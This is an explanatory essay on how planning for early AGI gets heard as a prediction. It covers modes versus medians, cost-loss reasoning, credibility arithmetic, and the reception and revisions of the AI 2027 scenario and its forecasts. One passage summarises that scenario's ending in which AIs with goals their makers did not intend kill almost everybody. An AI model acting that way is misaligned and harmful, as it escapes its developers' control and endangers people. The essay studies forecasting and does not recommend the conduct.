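# How planning for early AGI is heard as predicting it, and what that costs in credibility

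## Planning for a date and predicting it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and experts disagree about how near it is. An estimate of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive is called a timeline. People who worry about AGI often attach a year to their advice. An adviser might tell a ministry to "assume AGI by 2027", meaning that it should be ready in case AGI comes that early, because it would be least prepared for an early arrival. Another adviser might use the same words to mean that AGI will probably arrive by then. If 2027 ends without AGI, the second adviser will have to explain why the prediction failed, but the first may still have given good advice.

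A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability that the speaker states or implies. "There is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027" is a forecast. "AGI is coming in 2027" is also a forecast, but the listener has to infer the probability.

A planning assumption is a proposition that someone adopts in order to prepare, and the planner may think it unlikely. For each danger in the National Risk Register, the UK's public list of possible emergencies, the Cabinet Office describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and it tells readers that these scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". UKHSA, the country's health security agency, uses the same sentence for its own list. In west London, Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* draws the borough's "planning assumptions" from the national scenarios and warns residents that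 a risk's inclusion does not mean it is going to happen. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes planning for future pandemics as a priority and assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, but it puts the likelihood at 5–25%. Even at the top of that range, there is a 75% chance that the scenario does not happen. Readers can see this because the guide prints the likelihood beside the scenario, whereas "Assume AGI by 2027" comes with no likelihood.

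A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its writers may or may not present as the most likely one. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told such a story about the arrival of superhuman AI in *AI 2027*. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year, though they thought a later arrival more probable than not. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that there is value in working through specific hypotheses "even if a particular one is unlikely". A reader can find every step of a story plausible and still think the whole story unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%.

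Last, a conditional statement is a claim about what follows if a condition holds, and it does not assert that the condition holds. "If AGI arrives by 2027, no regulator will be ready" could be true even if AGI arrives in 2060. Forecasts can be conditional too. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" (roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI) would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies do slow down substantially, nobody can score the forecast. If they don't, and 2027 passes without such a system, the forecast missed, and the forecasters could not defend it by saying they were only planning.

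### The likeliest year and the halfway year

An uncertain forecaster spreads probability over many years, so the same forecast can produce more than one headline year. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines the modal year as the year in which it thinks a milestone is most likely to arrive. It defines the median as the date by which it sees a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived.

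The most likely year in a forecast can be well before the median. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord at Forethought, discusses the January 2026 forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

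In a hundred futures with those proportions, ten have such AI by some point in 2027, 27 have it by 2028, 50 have it by 2030, and ten still don't have it at some date beyond 2050. The mode comes before the median because AI cannot arrive earlier than the present but can arrive decades late, and those late futures make the median later without moving the mode. So "2028 is my most likely year" and "it probably won't have happened by 2028" both accurately described what one man believed on one day. A journalist who printed either sentence alone would have quoted him correctly, but the two quotes would have left readers with opposite impressions.

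Ord also divides the same probability by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would be ignoring 65% of the probability. He doesn't think stating the median solves this problem. He suspects almost everyone would take "four years" to mean somewhere between three and five, whereas Kokotajlo put 10% of his probability within one year and 10% beyond twenty-five. Ord thinks most people take a named year as the date from which they may complain that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they take it as a median.

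Kokotajlo's January numbers are already old by the standards of this subject. By April, his median for an "automated coder", a lower bar, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November he and his co-authors put the chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues gave was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

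Even after that news, it was still possible to plan for 2027 without predicting it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was slightly less than 50% likely, and he worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He still told readers to be prepared for very rapid advances in 2027. He wrote that a plan that presumes more time is not a good plan, and neither is one that presumes 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer.

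### Why a sound warning usually "fails"

Why prepare for something one thinks unlikely? Meteorologists have a simple rule for this, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets it out. Suppose that preparing costs *C* and averts a loss *L*, and that the event has probability *p*. Someone who prepares pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who does not prepare pays nothing if the event stays away and *L* if it comes, which averages out at *pL*. Preparing is therefore the cheaper policy when *pL* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

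*p* > *C*/*L*.

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, the threshold is 5%. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges the danger to be 10% on a hundred separate occasions and warns each time. People who prepare every time spend 100, while people who never prepare suffer about ten disasters and lose about 200. Heeding the warnings therefore halves the total, even though nothing happens on about ninety of the occasions. The warnings on those occasions are false alarms, meaning that the event they warned of did not follow, but the forecaster was right to give them.

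A threshold as low as 5% is not unusual. Richardson collects estimates of *C*/*L* from studies of real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour worth $10. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The ratio of the two costs is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false even though his probabilities are sound. The villagers in the fable lost patience at a false-alarm rate of around 67%. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's error may have been to overestimate how rational his neighbours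 were.

The rule is harder to apply to AGI. Nobody knows *C* or *L* with any precision, and the rule's benefits show up over many decisions, whereas AGI arrives once. Preparation may also avert only part of the loss. If it averts half, the threshold in the example doubles to 10%, and whether to act on the 10% warning becomes a toss-up. *C* also depends heavily on who is preparing. Ord's own forecast gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world dramatically) within five years. Given that forecast, he strongly recommends that governments hedge more against an early arrival, but he also thinks a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of its expected value, so an author should often go ahead and write it. Both recommendations follow from the rule, because *C* is small relative to *L* for a contingency plan but not for giving up a book.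 An unqualified "assume AGI by 2027", addressed to everybody, leaves out this comparison, which each listener has to make separately.

Still, the rule is enough to show why an unlikely date shouldn't be dismissed. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider "no eruption" credible. If the mayor prepared instead and the volcano didn't erupt, that would not show the volcanologist was wrong, since the forecast gave an 80% chance of no eruption.

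### What a quiet year should cost the speaker

It should think slightly less of the volcanologist, and we can calculate how much less. Suppose a warner gives the event a 20% chance by some date and a sceptic gives it 2%. A listener starts at even odds on which of them has the better picture of the world. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, the listener multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two speakers gave to what then happened.

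The warner had given an 80% chance that the date would pass without AGI, and the sceptic had given 98%. When that happens, the listener multiplies the odds that the warner is right by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and confidence in the warner falls from 50% to about 45%.

Suppose instead that the listener had heard the warner say 90%. If the warner had believed that, the quiet outcome would have had only a 10% chance, so the factor is 0.10/0.98 and the listener's confidence drops to about 9%. The same outcome now lowers confidence by 41 points instead of 5, and the mishearing accounts for the other 36.

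The exaggeration helps the warner only slightly even if the event arrives by the date. In that case, a listener who heard 20% raises their trust in the warner from 50% to about 91%, and a listener who heard 90% raises it to about 98%. Being heard as saying 90% instead of 20% therefore gains the warner 7 extra points of trust if the event arrives by the date, and loses them an extra 36 if it doesn't.

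Under the cost-loss rule with a 5% threshold, a warner who gives no probability and says only "assume it" is committed only to a probability above 5%. If that probability is barely above 5%, a quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.98, and confidence in the warner falls from 50% to 49%. Such a small loss seems to favour the warner, but it also gives sceptics some right to be irritated. Someone who loses almost no credibility when the date passes had not predicted much about it, and a warner who wants credit for foresight has to risk a larger loss.

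Some speakers do risk more credibility. Anyone who really said 90% deserves to have a listener's confidence in them fall to 9% if the prediction fails. The November 2026 forecast carries an intermediate risk. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that the forecaster and the sceptic who said 2% are equally likely to be right. If 2027 ends with neither a deliberate slowdown nor AI that outperforms the top experts, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should drop to about 40% if the forecaster said 35%, and to about 26% if the forecaster said 65%.

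A warner whose audience hears the forecast correctly will still lose credibility if enough dates pass quietly. Suppose the warner gives a 20% chance for each new date, while the sceptic repeats 2%. The listener's confidence in the warner is 40% after two quiet dates, 35% after three, 27% after five and 12% after ten. This is fair, because five successive chances of 20% add up to a 67% chance that the event will have come by the fifth date, and it didn't come. A warner who dismisses each miss as "only 20%" is ignoring that total. But the loss is much slower than when the audience hears 90%, since it takes about eleven quiet dates, correctly heard, to do the damage that one does when misheard.

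All of this assumes everyone agrees that the year passed without AGI, and they may not. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley but can't say exactly when they entered. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 already argued that current systems should count as AGI, though he would set the bar a bit higher. With a threshold this blurred, a warner and a sceptic can each claim that the same year proved them right, and the factor of 0.82 applies only if they agreed beforehand on what would count.

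### Three costs

The calculation covers one kind of damage, the loss of trust in the person who spoke, which can begin before any date has passed. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo said that his estimate was now around 2030, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus announced the news under the title *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He treated the later estimate as the collapse of a prediction, although 2027 had not yet begun. A year later the AI 2027 forecasters had moved back towards 2027. A revision is some evidence about a forecaster's judgement, but it differs from the evidence of a year passing without AGI, and the factors above do not measure it.

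Ord expects that when a named year passes without incident, listeners may write off the speaker "or the wider community they are part of", which includes people who warn about AI but never named a year. How fair this is depends on how far the warnings share a source. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a second warner, who gave no date, is reliable exactly when the first is. If the listener heard the first warner correctly, trust in the second falls from 50% to about 47% after the year passes. If the listener misheard the first warner's probability as 90%, it falls to about 30%. The second warner made no testable claim and had no chance to correct the mishearing, which is perhaps the strongest reason for colleagues to care how listeners understand one another's dates.

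The remaining harm is to the public, when people respond less to later warnings. Researchers call a fall in response or trust a cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms cause it. One can fall without the other. A villager may think the boy honest and still be tired of running up the hill. In Roulston and Smith's model, if *q* is the chance that someone acts on a warning, the expected cost is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. Keep the earlier figures, *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, and suppose there is a much graver warning, with *p* at 50%. If everyone acts on it, the expected cost is 1. If half of them have stopped listening, it is 5.5.

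Fear of that outcome gives forecasters a reason to keep quiet about moderate risks. Roulston and Smith made the simple assumption that the share of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn, so a service that warns at 30% gets a 30% response. The best threshold was then about 58%, given forecast probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and preparation that cost very little relative to the loss. At the time, the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. A forecaster who followed this reasoning would, for the public's benefit, say nothing about a 30% chance of disaster.

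Roulston and Smith expected many forecasters to be uncomfortable adjusting their forecasts to compensate for how the public responds. They advised forecasters who are not prepared to state and justify their assumptions about the audience to publish only probabilities and stay out of the decision. The result also depends on how quickly people stop responding. They assumed a curve for this and described the true relationship as poorly understood.

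## How the title year of AI 2027 was read

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, and probably far more people have seen the title than have read the scenario. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it on 3 April 2025, that year was earlier than any of their median forecasts. They had kept 2027 partly because of the evidence and partly because rewriting is hard work, and they explained this in places that were easy to miss.

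The plot of AI 2027 matters here because a later headline got it wrong. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027 they come close to automating programming, which speeds up AI research, and by about the end of that year a fictional company called OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everybody. In the other, it slows down for a few months to make its AIs safer, and people survive.

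### Why the story stayed in 2027

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began in January 2024, and had been since December 2022. Lifland wrote most of the first draft, although his own median at that point was 2038, eleven years later. In the discussion under Ord's Forethought essay, he explained that the team wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee.

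Over the next fifteen months, the gap between the two medians shrank from eleven years to three. Lifland's fell to 2035 in mid-2024, to 2032 by December and to 2031 by publication. Kokotajlo's rose to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. By publication, both medians were later than the story's date.

By then the team had a near-final draft. Lifland told AXRP that figures such as computing power were easy to adjust late, but that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. The team had written the story one period at a time and had already thrown away one complete version. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained the decision in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the team had kept 2027 because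 it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

The year in the title of AI 2027 reflected both Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI and the annoyance of redrafting. Only his estimate offers some evidence about when AGI might come, and nobody could tell from the title that both had influenced the choice of year.

### A forecast with its probability missing

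On its front page, AI 2027 calls its scenario "our best guess" at what the impact of superhuman AI might look like and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It says it is taking the risk of making concrete predictions so that people can check years later who was right. The site's description for search engines and social networks is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast".

AI 2027 also expresses plenty of doubt on the same page. It says it depicts "one of many possible futures" and describes its project as "an impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It still considers the attempt valuable, just as it is valuable for the US military to game out conflicts over Taiwan. That argument defends the scenario as a planning exercise, but it comes a few paragraphs after a promise of accuracy, which suggests a forecast.

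Alexander's post has the same mixture. Its subtitle is "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He summarises the story in the plain future tense, telling readers what coding agents will do in 2027, and only afterwards asks whether the team really thinks things will move this fast. He answers "Sort of no" and suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that fast. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest median Alexander mentioned, would presumably have put the chance higher, though still below half. Near the end, Alexander refers to "our 3-5 year timeline", which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030.

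Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 was "a predictive scenario", in contrast to the group's next project, which would partly prescribe what governments should do. On the largest questions, such as whether the AIs end up with goals their makers did not want, the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely, but they knew that many of the details were improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story.

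*AI 2027* was a forecast, and people who read it as one were right. If they made a mistake, it was in thinking the forecast was a confident one. The scenario can also help someone prepare for an early arrival, and the authors clearly hoped it would. But they cannot defend it by saying they only told people to be ready, because they wrote on the front page that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

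### Why a step-by-step story runs fast

Within two weeks of the scenario's publication, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, responded with *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He described the scenario's method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Building projects planned this way, even small ones, tend to finish late. Harms listed events that could interrupt AI development, including tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. He thought some surprises would speed AI up, but not by as much as others could slow it down. A story in which little goes wrong can therefore be more likely than any other single story and still end years before the median, which he put at around 2030 or 2031.

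Like the authors, public forecasters had a mode well before their median. Harms pointed out that the AGI forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where members of the public make predictions, also peaked at about the end of 2027, with medians in 2031.

Lifland knew of this problem and gave AXRP the example of a startling event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. AI 2027 tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks it probably should have included more strange events. But each particular event is unlikely, and critics can point to it as proof that the whole scenario is far-fetched.

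Harms expected people to look back on AI 2027 and call it too fast, because something the scenario left out would have happened. He knew of no way to avoid this, but he wished AI 2027 had predicted the backlash somewhere more visible than a footnote.

### What reached the readers

After a few weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and that 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Lifland said the size of the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The visit and view counts do not measure how many people came away believing that AGI was due in 2027.

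There is less evidence that the scenario reached the top of the US government. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Vice-President JD Vance "appeared to reference" it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. Even if he meant *AI 2027*, he could have taken the arms race seriously while ignoring the date.

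Marcus called AI 2027 a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Its authors could accept the first description up to a point, since they had invented a company and recruited a popular writer to make the story enjoyable. The description is a criticism only because AI 2027 also claimed to be a prediction. It fits awkwardly with Marcus's later announcement of a postponement, because a work of fiction has no date to postpone. Marcus is consistent if he means that AI 2027 presented fiction as a forecast, and I suspect that many sceptics felt the same way without separating the two complaints.

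Some readers were unsure whether *AI 2027* was exploring a scenario or predicting one. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a post on a sceptic's blog, introduces it as a paper that "explores (or 'predicts')" an AI explosion. Even Harms, who carefully explained the difference between mode and median, began by telling his readers that *AI 2027* predicts "a strong chance" that all humans will effectively be dead in six years, and gave the qualifications afterwards.

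Headlines, being shorter, left out more detail. The AI Futures Project lists one from the business magazine *Inc.* that begins "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In AI 2027, extinction comes in 2030, and only in one of the two endings, so the headline moved it forward three years and left out both the happier ending and the uncertainty. The Irish Examiner's headline does say "possible", but the word "delays" suggests that there had been a schedule. The article later reports that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

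AI 2027 left the uncertainty about the year out of its title before newspapers left it out of their coverage. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote a second ending partly because they feared a single one would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings follow from the same rapid progress in 2027. A visitor could see at once that the authors were unsure whether humanity would survive, but had to look much harder to learn that they were also unsure about the year.

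### Was the most likely year a fair choice?

After reading Ord's essay, one reader asked why the story wasn't called "AI 2031" if Kokotajlo's median was now about 2031. Ord pointed to the authors' account of how their views had changed, but the reader was still puzzled. He thought that with medians of 2028 and 2031 at publication, they should have picked 2029 or 2030. Choosing the most likely year felt a bit disingenuous to him. He also thought it imprudent, because once 2027 had passed, many people would say that the "tech-bro idiots" were always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. In his view, a date around 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer and still sounded extremely soon to the general public.

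Lifland replied that the mode is a fair choice as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and is presented transparently. Alexander estimated that the scenario was at the 80th percentile for speed, which puts 2027 at about the 20th percentile of arrival dates, within Lifland's range. Transparency is harder to judge. AI 2027 disclosed its authors' longer medians in a footnote, and Alexander also disclosed them in his launch post. That clears them of deceiving anyone, but it was not enough to inform most people, and the AI Futures Project conceded in January 2026 that it had not reported its old medians "very prominently".

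Another commenter defended the choice with an analogy. If you expect a project to take six months, the steps you can write out might add up to only four, with the other two months allowed for delays you can't specify. The four-month version is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. On this view, 2027 was the step-by-step version and the later medians included the allowance. The critic answered that "things go roughly as expected" would then mean sometime between 2028 and 2031, and 2027 would be the case with no delays. He seems right. The four-month plan is useful for finding mistakes in the steps, but it would be odd to print "four months" on the cover and expect the client to add the other two.

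The same commenter also gave a reply that did not depend on the mode, suggesting that if a serious danger might arrive much sooner than people expect, it is probably prudent to warn them even when the early date is less than 50% likely. Lifland said he had given some weight to communicating that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure this had been decisive. He also said that how well the title would spread was not an explicit consideration.

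This argument for warning people early is sound, and the cost-loss rule supports it. It is weaker as a defence of the title, because it would justify 2027 whether or not that was the most likely year, and the team had told readers that they were aiming for accuracy. *AI 2027* could have worked as both a warning and a prediction if a subtitle had given the team's rough chance of AI advancing that fast.

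A later year in the title would have delayed the scenario's test against events, but by less than the critic hoped. A title based on Kokotajlo's median would have been "AI 2028", and his median had moved later again by August 2025. If AI has visibly upended the world by the end of 2027, few people will complain that the title was a year or two early. If AI looks unimpressive by then, a scenario called "AI 2029" would also look doubtful. A later title would help if progress is fast but superintelligence is still some way off, which is plausible.

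The title could have left out the year. The team held a survey to choose the name, and Kokotajlo's first preference was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had made his reputation as a forecaster. He has since said that, of his top three, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better in hindsight. That title would also have had a fault, because the scenario spends far more time on how superintelligence arrives than on what it is like.

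Lifland told AXRP that the title led more people than he expected to focus on timelines. He thought this was good insofar as many of them came to believe that AGI could arrive soon. Others fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median forecast. Lifland was also disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, although the authors had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for them.

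### The note of 22 November 2025

More than seven months after publication, AI 2027 added a paragraph to its foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the authors wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 "was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They also linked to their latest forecasts.

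The work of redrafting explains why the story kept its date, but not why the foreword went so long without a short clarifying paragraph, which takes a few minutes to write. The authors probably thought they had already made their uncertainty clear. The AI Futures Project maintains that it emphasised this uncertainty several times in the original scenario, and describes the new paragraph as a way "to make it even more clear". People who have spent a year arguing about probability distributions may find it hard to imagine a reader taking "2027" as a deadline.

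Lifland has written that before the launch the AI 2027 team worked mostly on getting more people to read the scenario, and that it perhaps should have spent more time on what would happen if a great many did. He has also accepted that the team probably should have made its uncertainty about the date clearer in the first release, or taken the time to change the scenario's dates once Kokotajlo's median forecast changed.

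The timing suggests a further reason for the note. The authors added it in the same month as Kokotajlo's later estimate and Marcus's article about that estimate. The difference between a mode and a median could pass for a technicality while their estimates were close to the title year, but once the estimates had moved away from it, that difference determined whether they seemed to have adjusted a forecast or abandoned one. The authors have not said that the note was connected to that episode, so this is an inference from the dates.

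The delay mattered because the first wave of nearly a million visitors saw the page without the note. The note is also incomplete. It links the words "somewhat longer" to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms, but it does not give the medians of 2028 and 2031, or how likely the authors had thought it that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027.

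## How revisions to the AI 2027 forecast were reported

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their estimates later for nine months after publishing AI 2027, then earlier again over the next ten. Newspapers treated the later dates as a postponed apocalypse, and some treated the earlier ones as a retraction.

The estimates need careful reading because the team changed which milestone it discussed most. It first focused on AGI, meaning AI that matches top human experts, and during 2026 it concentrated on two less demanding milestones. An "automated coder" exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is defined by a similar test for the company's research staff. The medians below come from the team's own posts.

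| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
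| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Between January and April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. A reader who compared his "December 2030" from January with his "mid-2028" from April, which refer to different milestones, would wrongly conclude that he had moved his AGI forecast two and a half years earlier.

The forecasters also changed an assumption behind their dates. For a long time they had not agreed on whether the dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Their documentation implied that the dates did, but some forecasters assumed otherwise. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) decided in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to base the dates from then on on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Journalists could hardly have reported this condition earlier, since the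 forecasters had not agreed on it.

### The January headlines

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new computer model of AI progress, and in January 2026 several publications reported the dates it produced. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *The Independent* wrote of a "doom timeline". *Inc.* reported that the expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline, and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

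The AI Futures Project responded by sorting the errors into three kinds and listing which publications had made each, and it added the Washington Post to the list. It accused the Guardian, *Inc.* and the Mirror of implying that the authors had once been confident of an AI milestone in 2027. Even Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI in April 2025 was 2028, so he had thought AGI by the end of 2027 less likely than not.

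The Guardian, the Independent, the Post and the Mirror had also compared two kinds of number. For the old forecast they used 2027, the authors' most likely year. For the new one they used the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. That date isn't the most likely year, and it isn't necessarily the median either. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so median inputs give a total of four. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within four years, and the median total is seven. The Post also made a simpler version of this mistake, comparing the old most likely year with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X.

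The same four newspapers also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings, which gave slower progress, and a note in the top left corner identified them as his. After the articles appeared, the team made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The errors exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved. If a bare year is counted as its midpoint, as the AI Futures Project does, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by three and a half. Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved by only one, from 2027 to 2028. Comparing his old most likely year with his new median gives a delay of three and a half years. Comparing it with Lifland's new median gives seven and a half years, more than twice the change in either man's median.

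The headlines may have misled readers most through the event they attached to the date, a problem the AI Futures Project's list leaves out. The new estimates were for when AI would reach certain stages of ability. The authors do think AI might kill everyone, but an estimate of when AI will automate programming is not an estimate of when that would happen. The word "exactly" was especially odd, since the authors had just described themselves as highly uncertain.

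The team accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of old modes with new outputs "wrong, but tricky", because it hadn't displayed its new mode or its old medians prominently and had noticed that other readers were confused too. This seems fair, since a reporter on a deadline would have found 2027 in the scenario's title and later dates on the model's website, but would have had to search for an old median to compare them with.

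Reporters had less excuse for implying that the authors had been confident, because by January the foreword to AI 2027 had included its clarifying paragraph for more than a month. They either did not read it or did not think it changed the story. The authors can point to the note if they are accused of hiding their uncertainty, but it evidently had little effect on how others described them.

The revision also made little difference to the advice to prepare for early AGI. Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, several times the 5% threshold in the earlier cost-loss example, so people who were preparing in April 2025 had no reason to stop in January 2026.

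### Marking the scenario against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that, overall, the measures it checked had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario's 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take about 32 months. Its jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

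Individual results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. The overall figure also depended on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which is to their credit, since the higher ones would have made them look better.

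The forecasters also reported a more embarrassing result. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, where length is the time the tasks take people. Progress on coding tasks was almost exactly as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' original model, but only 66% as fast as on the graph they had shown the public, which contained an error. This result is a better reason to doubt them than anything in the January headlines.

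A critic at Second Thoughts objected that 65% was too generous. By the authors' own estimate, AI's speedup of AI research was only 17% of the predicted level, and the critic thought the average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had attributed the 17% figure mainly to a lower estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. One of the authors pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Neither point shows that AI was speeding up research as much as AI 2027 had predicted, and the November update would depend on that speedup.

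By then the forecasts had started to move earlier. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In July the authors raised their grade from 65% to about 75%. In August, with slightly earlier dates and what they considered better methods, they wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later they admitted that their model had been badly wrong, this time because it predicted slower progress than had occurred.

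### What METR found at Anthropic

The evidence that surprised them came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

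METR relied heavily on an index that combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

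METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model let them work about twelve times as fast, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that members of METR's team disagreed about parts of the assessment.

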